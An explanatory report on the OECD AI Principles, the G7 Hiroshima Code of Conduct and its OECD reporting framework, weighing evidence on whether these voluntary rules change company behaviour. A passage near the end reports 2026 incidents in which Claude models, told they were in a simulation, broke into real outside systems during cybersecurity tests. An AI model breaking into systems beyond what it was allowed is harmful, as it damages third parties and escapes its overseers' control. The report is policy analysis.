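# The OECD AI Principles and the G7 Hiroshima AI Process: voluntary international rules for advanced AI

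## Soft law and the OECD AI Principles

The OECD AI Principles and the Hiroshima AI Process are two linked sets of voluntary international rules for artificial intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the Principles in May 2019, mainly with governments in mind. The OECD is a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compares its members' policies and writes common standards for them. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process at a summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. The process led to a Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a public framework in which these organisations report how they apply the code.

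No court can enforce these rules. Defenders see that as a strength because such rules are quick to write and easy to sign up to. Critics doubt that they change anyone's behaviour. The Principles are the oldest of these rules, and seven years of experience with them provide some early evidence on that dispute.

### Soft law and treaties

Soft law means written rules that governments or companies agree to follow but that no court can enforce as law. A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law on those that ratify it. The two can cover the same subject in almost the same words, and they differ mostly in procedure.

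A state usually joins a treaty by signing and then ratifying it, the step by which it declares itself bound. In many countries the government may ratify only after parliament has approved the text, and a US president needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. Soft law requires none of these steps, so ministers can accept it on their own authority in a single meeting, and a company can accept it by letter.

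A party that breaches a treaty commits a wrong under international law. The other parties can demand that it stop and repair the damage, and if the breach is serious, they can suspend the treaty towards it. Some treaties also let them go to a court or an arbitrator. Breaking a soft-law promise has only political consequences, such as awkward questions at the next meeting and perhaps criticism in a report.

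An OECD Recommendation can be amended faster than a treaty. The parties to a treaty normally have to negotiate the new text and then ratify it, and a state that declines can stay on the old version. The OECD changed its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the Principles, without a vote in any parliament. The responsible committee approved a new definition of an "AI system" on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it 23 days later, on 8 November. The Council can abrogate a Recommendation just as simply. In March 2025 it abrogated four on the treatment of foreign investors because the OECD's declaration on international investment, updated in 2023, now covered many of the same principles (OECD, 2025).

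### What an OECD Recommendation is

The OECD produces both binding and non-binding rules. Its Anti-Bribery Convention is a treaty, and its Council, on which every member country sits, can adopt Decisions, which bind all members except those that abstain. But the OECD counts the vast majority of its roughly 270 legal instruments in force as non-binding, and most of the familiar ones are Recommendations, which the Council also adopts. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD calls it "a political commitment" and expects that those who accept it "will do their best to implement" it. Non-member countries may accept it too, and anyone who formally does so, member or not, is called an adherent.

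A committee drafts a Recommendation, and the Council adopts it by consensus. The AI Recommendation began in what is now called the Digital Policy Committee. The committee set up a group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. It turned their output into a draft, approved it in mid-March and sent it to the Council, where ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, about eight months after the experts first met.

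Adherents should promote and implement the principles for everyone involved with AI, and build the recommendations for governments into their national policies. The committee must report to the Council on implementation by May 2029, five years after the latest revision, and at least once a decade after that. The text contains no complaints procedure or penalties.

The OECD maintains that its standards nonetheless have a high level of implementation, and attributes this to evidence, consensus and periodic review. Its own reviews show more mixed results. A 2024 report to the Council on the Recommendation on environmental assessment, which dates from 1979, concluded that most adherents carry it out but that some still have "important implementation gaps", including in public participation.

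### The ten principles

The official text has two halves. The first holds five values-based principles, which apply to all "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in the life of an AI system. That takes in both developers, who build models and systems, and deployers, who put them to use in their own products or work. In plain terms:

- 1.1, inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: people should steer AI towards results that are good for humanity and the planet, such as narrower inequalities.
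- 1.2, the rule of law, human rights and democratic values: AI actors should respect all of these, including fairness and privacy, and build in safeguards such as human oversight.
- 1.3, transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom its output harms should get enough information to challenge it.
- 1.4, robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly throughout their lives, under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use.
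- 1.5, accountability: AI actors should answer for their systems, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risk at every phase.

The second half holds five recommendations to governments:

- 2.1: invest in AI research and development, and encourage private investment in it.
- 2.2: foster the data, computing power and networks that trustworthy AI needs, and ways of sharing them.
- 2.3: shape rules that let AI move from the laboratory into use, for instance through controlled test environments, and that fit with other countries' rules.
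- 2.4: train people for work with AI, and support workers whom it displaces.
- 2.5: co-operate across borders on the principles themselves, on technical standards and on comparable statistics.

Much of the second list is about getting more AI sooner. A government could satisfy a good part of it with a research budget and a skills programme. The first list is closer to what most people would call rules, but its duties come with escape clauses such as "as appropriate", "where feasible and useful" and "consistent with the state of the art". Under principle 1.4, a system should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks, but the text offers no test of what is reasonable. This wording makes the Principles easy to sign, but it also makes it hard to show that any particular act is a breach.

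### Adherents and the G20

The first 42 countries to sign up were the OECD's then 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Colombia and Costa Rica have since become members. Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had also adhered by December 2023, according to the OECD's five-year report to the Council (2024). With the European Union, the total was 47 in May 2024. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025. The Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counts it among ten adherents that are not OECD members, which brings the total to 48.

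China and India are not on the list, but the Principles reached them through the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes both. At the Osaka summit in June 2019, a month after the OECD vote, G20 leaders welcomed the non-binding "G20 AI Principles", which their ministers had drawn from the OECD text. The ministers reproduced both halves of that text, but the G20 "supports" the five values-based principles and only "takes note" of the five recommendations to governments.

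So China's head of state has endorsed language on fairness, transparency and accountability that originated in the OECD, which is a diplomatic achievement for a text barely a month old. But welcoming the principles in a summit declaration is a much weaker commitment than adhering to the Recommendation. China is not expected to make its best efforts to follow the Recommendation, and the OECD's five-yearly review of adherents does not cover it.

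### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The 2019 text predates ChatGPT and the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined" objectives. This definition had begun to look dated, because chatbots mainly produce other kinds of output and a system that learns from data may pursue objectives that nobody wrote down. In November 2023 the Council therefore revised the definition to allow "explicit or implicit" objectives, add "content" to the list of outputs, and recognise that some systems keep changing after deployment.

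Ministers revised the Principles on 3 May 2024. The most concrete addition, in principle 1.4, is that mechanisms should exist, as appropriate, so that people can override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. Another addition is that AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI, while respecting freedom of expression. Ministers also extended the safeguards in principle 1.2 to cover deliberate and accidental misuse, and moved risk management into the principle on accountability, where it now also covers intellectual property and labour rights. They added the word "interoperable" to recommendation 2.3. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post on the update, defines this as national regulations that may differ but do not conflict.

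Other edits were small. Principle 1.1 is one long sentence, and only its ending changed:

- Before: "thus invigorating inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being"
- After: "thus invigorating inclusive growth, well-being, sustainable development and environmental sustainability"

The OECD presented the update as a response to general-purpose and generative AI, but neither term appears in the preamble, the definitions or the ten principles. The definition covers generative systems through the word "content", and the new passages on misuse and disinformation apply to any AI system. This general wording keeps the text from ageing quickly, as intended, but it also means that the Principles contain no duties specific to developers of the most capable models. The G7's Code of Conduct was meant to fill that gap.

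### From the OECD's definition to the EU AI Act

The definition of an AI system is the clearest case of this soft law becoming hard law. In April 2024, the OECD told its Council that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty had adopted its updated wording. The timing helped, as EU negotiators reached their political deal on the Act in December 2023, a month after the OECD's revision. "Adopted" is nearly right, but the texts are not identical.

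| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, since November 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | same as OECD 2023 |
| Core activity | makes outputs for those objectives | infers from its input how to generate outputs | same as OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus content | same as OECD 2023 |
| What it influences | "real or virtual" environments | "physical or virtual" environments | same as OECD 2023 |
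| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary" in it | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | absent | systems "vary" in it | a system "may exhibit" it |

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system takes its core almost word for word from the OECD's, but it treats autonomy and adaptiveness differently. The OECD text covers these in a separate second sentence, which says that AI systems vary in both. The EU legislators moved them into the main definition. For autonomy, they used the phrase from the OECD's 2019 version, which the OECD had just replaced.

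The change matters much more in a statute than it would in a policy document, because a statute's definition decides who has legal duties. A company can now argue that its software operates with no autonomy and so falls outside the Act's rules for AI systems. It can't avoid those rules by arguing that its software never adapts after deployment, because under the definition a system only "may" do so. The Act's preamble narrows the definition further by excluding systems that only execute rules defined solely by humans. If the definition covers a company's software, the company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for practices that the Act prohibits outright.

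This is probably the strongest evidence that the Recommendation has had practical effects. But the EU borrowed only vocabulary. The prohibitions, duties and fines came from the EU's own legislative process. Sharing the OECD's definition doesn't commit other countries to copy those rules, and they can pass a strict law, a lenient one or none at all.

### How the OECD tracks what governments do

The OECD's main instrument is a twice-yearly survey that invites national contact points in about 70 jurisdictions to report their AI policies, including details such as budget and target group. It publishes the answers in an online database, which in January 2024 held 1,020 initiatives, 850 of them from adherents. The OECD also counted 41 adherents with a national AI strategy and three more that were writing one. In 2017, only a few countries had a strategy. The OECD says the redesigned database, the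 Policy Navigator, covers more than 1,300 initiatives.

The OECD concluded from figures like these in 2024 that adherents were implementing the Recommendation. The inference is weak because governments report on themselves, and a rising total can mean more policy or just more diligent reporting. The OECD also found that national strategies have much in common with the Principles, but the Principles include research funding and skills training, and it is hard to imagine an AI strategy without those. Direct borrowing is better evidence. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their strategies draw on the Principles, and the OECD sees them reflected in the British and Israeli cross-sector AI principles, but nobody knows what these governments would have done otherwise. There is even less evidence on results, since the OECD described mechanisms for monitoring and evaluating national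 strategies as "still rare".

In February, the OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index, a composite measure of how countries implement the Recommendation, based on 28 indicators. Statisticians put the indicators on a common scale, estimate missing data, then weight and combine the results. This allows comparisons that a list of policies cannot support. But in a composite score, heavy research spending can mask limited work elsewhere. The Index also covers only OECD member countries, so it omits adherents such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore.

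The Index's largest limit is that it leaves out the half of the Principles that applies to developers and deployers. *AI Index*, the OECD's project page for an earlier stage of the work, described a plan to draw on all ten principles and to measure the trustworthiness of AI policies and practices as well as their innovativeness. The published Index follows only the five recommendations to governments, an understandable choice because investment and skills are far easier to count than fairness or accountability. The OECD's closest equivalent for developers and deployers is its AI Incidents Monitor, which collects press reports of AI-related harms and hazards from around the world. These reports can show that something went wrong, but they seldom show whether the company involved had a risk-management process of the kind principle 1.5 describes, so finding that out requires asking the companies.

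## The G7 Code of Conduct and its reporting framework

Asking the companies is roughly what the G7 ended up doing, although the questionnaire was not ready until 21 months after the Hiroshima summit.

### From Hiroshima to Trento

At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, G7 leaders told their ministers to develop an international framework for advanced AI. On 30 October, the leaders welcomed the first two documents, both meant for developers (G7, 2023). The International Guiding Principles have 11 points, which the Code of Conduct expands into 11 actions.

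In December 2023, the G7's digital ministers adopted another set of principles with a confusingly similar name, the International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes these as covering the design, development, deployment and use of advanced AI. A hospital that only uses a chatbot therefore falls under the December principles, whereas the G7 addressed the October principles and the Code to the company that built the chatbot.

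The G7 had promised in the Code to develop ways of monitoring it. Ministers took this up at Trento, in Italy, on 15 March 2024, but only for organisations that commit to the Code "on a voluntary basis". The G7 then gave the job to the OECD. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) reports that 20 organisations from 10 countries tested a draft that summer, among them AI developers, auditing firms and universities. The OECD launched the finished framework on 7 February 2025. Its introductory web page, *G7 reporting framework*, describes the framework as "informed by leading AI developers", so some likely respondents had a say in the questions, as did academics and civil society groups.

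Japan has gathered support from governments outside the G7. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD ministerial meeting on 2 May 2024, with 49 initial supporters, according to the article *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. By March 2026 the group had 66 member countries and regions, and a Partners' Community of 38 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and the World Bank. Those figures come from *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that is itself a partner. Member governments support the aims of the process, and the partners encourage developers to report. But membership doesn't oblige companies in those countries to follow the Code, so the number of members mostly measures diplomatic support.

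### The 11 actions

The actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* fall into four rough groups.

| Purpose | Action | Most concrete element |
|---|---|---|
| Control risks | 1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life | Internal and independent external testing, especially before release |
| Control risks | 2. Deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws, as an example |
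| Control risks | 6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders | Limited access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model |
| Inform others | 3. Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | A transparency report for every significant new release |
| Inform others | 4. Share information on risks and incidents with companies, governments and researchers | Information on attempts to get round safeguards |
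| Inform others | 5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management | Staff training in those policies |
| Inform others | 7. Help users to recognise AI-generated content | Data that identify the service or model behind the content |
| Benefit society | 8. Prioritise research on safety and societal risks | Topics such as protecting children |
| Benefit society | 9. Prioritise AI for the world's greatest challenges | Climate, health and education |
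| Benefit society | 10. Help to develop and adopt international technical standards | Standards for watermarking |
| Protect data | 11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | Tests of whether systems divulge confidential data |

Action 1 contains the Code's most specific passage, a list of seven kinds of risk that companies should consider when they test. The list covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; control of physical systems and critical infrastructure; models that copy themselves or train other models; bias; threats to democracy; and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The list is fairly bold for seven governments to have agreed on in 2023, but companies commit only to "devote attention to" these risks "as appropriate".

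The other actions follow the same pattern. Companies should store model weights in an "appropriately secure environment" and label AI content "where technically feasible". The wording on copyright is even weaker, since the G7 only encourages "appropriate safeguards". All 11 actions apply "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", and the company itself estimates those risks.

The Code sets no computing-power threshold and no level of capability or risk at which a company must add safeguards or stop. Its scope is also loose, because the G7 defines "advanced AI systems" only as including "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". The closest it comes to a limit is a statement in the introduction that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. Two companies could accept that statement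 and still disagree about whether to release the same model.

Some of this vagueness was deliberate. The G7 presented the Code as guidance to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and left each jurisdiction free to apply the actions in its own way. It also called the Code a "living document" that it would review and update. CAIDP's timeline of the process runs to March 2026 and shows no revision.

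### How a company reports

An organisation can take part if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD, adheres to the OECD Recommendation, or belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. Organisations based in India qualify through the Partnership. China meets none of the three conditions, so companies based there cannot take part.

The first version of the form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions under seven themes:

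- identifying and evaluating risks (8 questions)
- managing risks and information security (8)
- transparency about advanced AI systems (5)
- organisational governance and incidents (8)
- labelling and tracing AI-generated content (2)
- research on safety and societal risks (4)
- wider human and global interests (4)

Each theme lists the actions of the Code that it covers. Nearly all the questions call for free text, and many contain several questions. One question on security has five parts, ranging from how the company protects its model weights to whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the whole form takes three to four hours. That is enough time to describe existing practices, but hardly enough to gather new evidence about whether they work.

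Before submitting, the organisation ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate and truthful to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then checks that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work, as set out in *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a page of rules for participants. The OECD can request further information that it will not publish, but it does not assess whether the answers are true.

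The OECD then publishes the report in full under the company's name. Companies must leave out confidential information, which is reasonable, but it means the reports can't contain much of the evidence an outsider would need to judge them, particularly on security. The OECD also lists companies that commit to the Code and complete the form, with their logos, under the name HAIP Brand. It states that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance, but a customer who sees a logo on an OECD page may miss that statement.

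The rules require participants to submit a new report at least every 12 months, but when the OECD (2026) announced the second version of the framework, it "invited" organisations to update their reports annually.

### Delisting

The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page on any of four grounds:

- The organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction.
- It has not completed the framework for over a year.
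- It fails to answer a request for a further submission in time.
- It acted in a way that is "not in line with its submission", or gave information that it did not believe to be accurate.

The last ground is the closest the framework comes to enforcement. Without it, a company could describe good safety practices in its report and then ignore them without risking its listing. But the rule compares a company's conduct with its own report, so a company that writes vaguely runs less risk than one that makes precise promises. The rules also provide no investigator and no complaints procedure. Since the OECD does not check the substance of reports, it would probably have to learn of a breach from a journalist, a regulator or a whistleblower.

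The OECD does not appear to have delisted any organisation. Organisations submitted 25 reports in 2025 using the first version of the form, and all 25 were still on the OECD's public list on 30 November 2026. Nine of them, including Amazon's and SoftBank's, were more than a year old with no newer report from the same organisation. The OECD may have been lenient because it was moving companies to a new form. Still, lateness is the easiest of the four grounds to establish, because the OECD only has to check dates. If it doesn't act on lateness, it seems unlikely to act on a company's conduct, which it would have to investigate.

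### Version 2.0

The first form gave companies so much freedom that their reports were hard to compare. According to Bogen and colleagues, companies told the OECD they were unsure whether to describe the whole organisation or particular systems, and whether to write as a developer or a deployer. The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Microsoft said it contributed through an informal task force led by the OECD, according to IT Brief Australia.

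In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, an organisation first states whether it is a model developer, an application developer that builds products on top of models, a deployer, or more than one of these. Icons show which roles the OECD recommends each question for. About two thirds of the 31 numbered questions are for all three roles, and only one, on the sources of training data, is for model developers alone.

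The bigger change is that most questions now begin with checkboxes, often followed by space for free text. For example, a company can tick the practices it uses to find risks, including internal red teaming (having its own people attack the system to expose weaknesses), red teaming by outsiders and public benchmarks. Anyone can now easily count how many companies use outside red teams, which was laborious with the old essay answers. But a tick doesn't show whether the outsiders spent an afternoon or three months on the system. That detail can only come from the free text, and its quality still depends on the company.

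Some of the checkboxes are odd. For example, one of the safeguards a company can tick for lawful use of training data is that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of the data. This is closer to a legal argument that training doesn't infringe copyright than to a safeguard, and a company can tick it without changing anything it does.

Other additions go further than the Code. The OECD now asks companies how they define the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable" unless mitigated. The G7 left these thresholds out. A company with no formal thresholds can describe its decision process instead. Another new question could be quite revealing if companies answer it fully. It covers who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place first.

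The OECD also added questions on AI agents, systems that plan and act with some autonomy, often by using software tools. The Code mentions the risks of "tool use" but not agents as such. Organisations now report whether they develop or deploy agents and, if so, whether they restrict what the agents can do, monitor them, log their actions and let humans interrupt them. They can also tick "Not currently implemented". The OECD also asks how organisations assess risks from several agents interacting, and whether they tell users when an AI system is acting on their behalf, such as by making a purchase.

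The questionnaire has become the part of the Hiroshima process that changes with the technology. It can change quickly because adding a question creates no new duty for companies. For example, a company can complete the form even if it reports no controls on its AI agents.

### Action 3 and OpenAI's answer

Action 3, on public reporting, is a good example to trace from the Code to a company's answer, because much of the evidence is public. The G7 asks for transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases". These reports should include, for example, details of safety evaluations, the system's limitations, its effects on society and the results of red teaming.

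The OECD turned this into question 3a in the first version of the form, asking companies whether they publish such reports, how often they update them, how new significant releases appear in them, and which of the listed kinds of information the reports contain.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a fairly full answer. The company "typically" publishes "system cards", which describe a model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests, for significant new releases that "advance the frontier of capabilities" or bring new kinds of risk. The G7 had asked for a report on all significant releases, so both the word "typically" and the condition about capabilities or risk make OpenAI's answer narrower than the request. The OECD's three checks could not have detected this difference, because the answer was complete and came from an eligible country.

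Anyone can open the 12 documents OpenAI links to, compare their contents with the G7's list and look for products that have no card. But a missing card would not show that OpenAI had departed from its report, because OpenAI decides which releases advance the frontier. The cards also don't show whether the company ran its tests as described or left out unwelcome results. For some tests, OpenAI names outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo, whom readers could ask about the work.

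OpenAI's answer on security is much harder to check. The company reports that it gives access to unreleased model weights only to people whose roles require it, and that it has a dedicated insider threat team. It also mentions an independent audit at least once a year, but the answer includes no findings from one. There are good reasons not to publish the details of a security system, and these claims may well be true, but outsiders have to take them on trust.

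Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers question 3a more firmly, saying that the company publishes a card or an addendum "with each model release". This is easier to test, because a single release without either would contradict it. But most of Anthropic's other answers only direct the reader to sections of its own website, which can change. *Voluntary Commitments*, the section that many of the answers point to, now refers to SB 53, a California law on advanced AI signed five months after Anthropic filed its report. Someone who follows the link today won't see quite the same text that Anthropic vouched for in April 2025. The OECD checks that links work, but this doesn't preserve the earlier text of the pages.

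Version 2.0 makes answers on public reporting easier to compare, but it also makes a qualification like OpenAI's easier to miss. The OECD used to ask how new significant releases appear in a company's documentation. It now asks how often the company "usually" updates its reports, and a company that skips the occasional release can truthfully tick "At or before major product releases".

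## What company reports and compliance studies show

### Who has reported

Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, which closed in April 2025, and six more followed by the end of the year. Organisations submitted 31 reports under version 2.0 between June and September 2026. The OECD published these together on 2 October and added four more in November.

Much of the growth came from France, where no organisation reported in 2025 and nine did in the 2026 round, after the OECD launched the new form in Paris under France's G7 presidency. The nine include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 filed again, including a preparatory school in Korea. The other nine, including the Israeli model developer AI21, had not done so by 30 November.

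Among the best-known developers of advanced models, participation has hardly changed.

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026, by 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 April | 2 October |
| Anthropic | 15 April | 2 October |
| Microsoft | 15 April | 2 October |
| Google | 18 April | 2 October |
| Amazon | 31 October | none |
| Cohere | none | 2 October |
| Mistral | none | none |
| Meta | none | none |
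| xAI | none | none |

By late May 2026, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new reporting form, including Amazon, Mistral, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. By 30 November, only about 20 of them, little more than a third, had filed. Anthropic also filed, though it was not on the list of pledges. The organisations that had not filed have not strictly broken their pledges, because the OECD only encouraged them to report by 1 September, and its next analysis will include reports received by 15 January 2027. Still, most had not filed after six months, even though completing a questionnaire is probably one of the easiest commitments in the Hiroshima process to keep.

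### The OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports

The OECD itself published the first study of the reports, Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). It reviews the 20 reports available at the time, which did not yet include Amazon's, and describes common practices under each of the form's seven themes.

The OECD blog post *G7 AI transparency reporting* lists ten findings from the results. Larger technology companies tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole and evaluated them with more advanced methods. Developers of highly capable models reported capability thresholds at which they add safeguards, which the Code does not call for. Companies that sell to consumers published system cards, while those that sell to other businesses mostly put the information in contracts, where the public can't read it. Most organisations told users when AI was involved,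 but few had adopted watermarks or similar technical labels, and larger firms were still piloting them.

This is a useful catalogue of the practices companies describe, but it relies on their own accounts, so it can't show how well those practices work. The blog post concludes that transparency is "becoming a norm, not an exception", but its twenty participants volunteered, so their reports can't establish what is normal among companies.

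### Why companies report, and why they object to ranking

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 organizations to submit reports, mostly Japanese companies but also four American ones, and published the results in *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*. Some companies wrote their reports to show governments that they followed international norms or were ready for future regulation. Others wrote for business customers or the public, including students looking for jobs.

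Many participants said that preparing the report was as valuable as publishing it, because departments had to agree on terms and on who was responsible for what. This is the closest thing to evidence that reporting changes anything inside a company. The OECD's analysis and *Reporting Framework*, a web page on the scheme from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, report the same benefit. All three accounts draw on the same small group of volunteers, so their agreement adds little evidence. Clearer responsibilities might well lead to safer products, but nobody has followed a company long enough to find out.

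At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, the researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports. Several participants objected strongly because they feared that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and turn the exercise into a contest to look good.

The objection has some merit, because a company that admits to a gap could score worse than one that avoids mentioning it. But a good reputation is the main reward a voluntary scheme can offer, and outsiders can't reward good practice if they can't compare companies. Bogen and colleagues also saw that companies with better practices gain little when readers can't tell them apart from the rest, and that companies with weaker practices have a reason to resist comparison.

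### The Brookings study

Bogen and colleagues produced the most thorough outside study for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. They read the 24 reports available in late November 2025, gathered 110 survey responses and interviewed companies, civil society groups and people who had designed the framework. Earlier studies had covered only organisations that reported, but this one also sought out some that knew the framework and had not reported.

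The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, according to Bogen and colleagues. Microsoft's was the longest. The shortest came from Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, and Anthropic's was 10 pages. About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about its models.

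Two other findings matter more for judging whether companies follow the Code. First, the reports contained few numbers. Companies described their red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, so readers often could not tell how the systems performed. Second, most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or piloting, so a plan to set up a safety committee could look much like a description of an existing one.

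Bogen and colleagues put some of the blame on the first form, which often asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. They also noticed some of the companies with the most resources, and under the most public scrutiny, gave less detail than they could have and pointed readers to documents of their own choosing. Telecoms and IT services firms wrote methodically about ethics committees and legal reviews but said little about risks specific to advanced AI.

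The survey is the weakest part of the study. The team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of all respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The answers are therefore weak evidence about companies in general.

In a survey, organisations that had reported could answer yes, maybe or no when asked whether completing the form had helped change their internal policies. The published study gives no tally of the answers. Even a small tally would have been interesting, although companies have an obvious reason to say that an exercise they volunteered for was worthwhile.

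Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it was published. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings. The study does include an unflattering finding about the framework's insiders. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the framework had filed a report.

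### First results from version 2.0

The OECD has begun to publish findings from the 31 new reports. *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD staff blog post of 23 November 2026, describes the reports as evidence of how organisations put their commitments into practice. That description is generous, since the OECD still publishes the answers without verifying them. But the checkboxes make it possible to count answers, whereas the analysis of the first round mostly had to rely on words like "many" and "some".

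The most interesting counts so far concern AI agents. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them. Some have a handful of internal research agents, while others have put agent features into thousands of product releases. Of these 26:

- 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents
- 16 describe how they deal with agents when managing risks over a system's life
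- 8 describe risk assessments that cover the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach

The last figure is the most worrying because the damage an agent can do depends largely on what it has access to. A model that is harmless in a chat window might be dangerous if it has a company's passwords. Assessing the whole system doesn't have to take a large staff. One organisation with fewer than ten employees checks which tools each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action".

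Even so, the figure of 8 out of 26 is based on companies' descriptions, so the true number could be higher or lower. Some companies may assess the whole system without mentioning it, and others may describe an assessment that they carry out badly.

### The testing incidents of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The OECD's 4 December blog post, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, opens with incidents of this kind.

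The Hiroshima reports are a poor source of information on the incidents. The OECD lists Anthropic's and Google's 2026 reports under the second quarter, which ended a month before Anthropic's first disclosure, so neither is likely to discuss them. It lists OpenAI's and Microsoft's reports under the third quarter.

Anthropic's own risk report cited recent cyber incidents, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry of 14 August in the OECD's incident monitor. One part of the OECD was therefore recording the matter from press coverage while another waited for the yearly questionnaires. More timely reporting would only partly fix this. Although the G7 asks companies to share information about incidents, a company can describe its incident procedures in full without mentioning any incident.

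### Scores on the White House commitments

Even an accurate report does not show whether a company has kept its promises. The most detailed attempt to check this examined the eight voluntary commitments that the White House secured from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in July 2024. These commitments are separate from the G7's Code but overlap heavily with it, and include red teaming, protecting model weights, labelling AI content and public reporting. Only seven of the 16 signatories have filed a Hiroshima report.

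*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on societal risks, for instance, became four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. The team looked for evidence in documents that each company had itself published by 31 December 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

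The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored highest. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The 17% score is better evidence of secrecy than of bad security, and it does not prove that companies ignored the security commitment. A zero means that the team did not find enough public evidence, and companies had not promised to publish any, except under the commitment on public reporting. They also have good reasons to keep security details private. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the security commitment was a poor fit for them.

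Wang and colleagues trace the underlying problem to the design of the White House commitments, which included no way to monitor them or tell the public what companies had done. The OECD fills part of that gap through its framework by asking companies how they protect model weights and publishing the answers. But the study's evidence predates the first Hiroshima report, so the scores can't show whether the framework has made companies more open.

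### The MIT study of large companies

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looked well beyond the companies that sign AI codes. The team, mostly from the research group MIT FutureTech, studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. People then checked the results.

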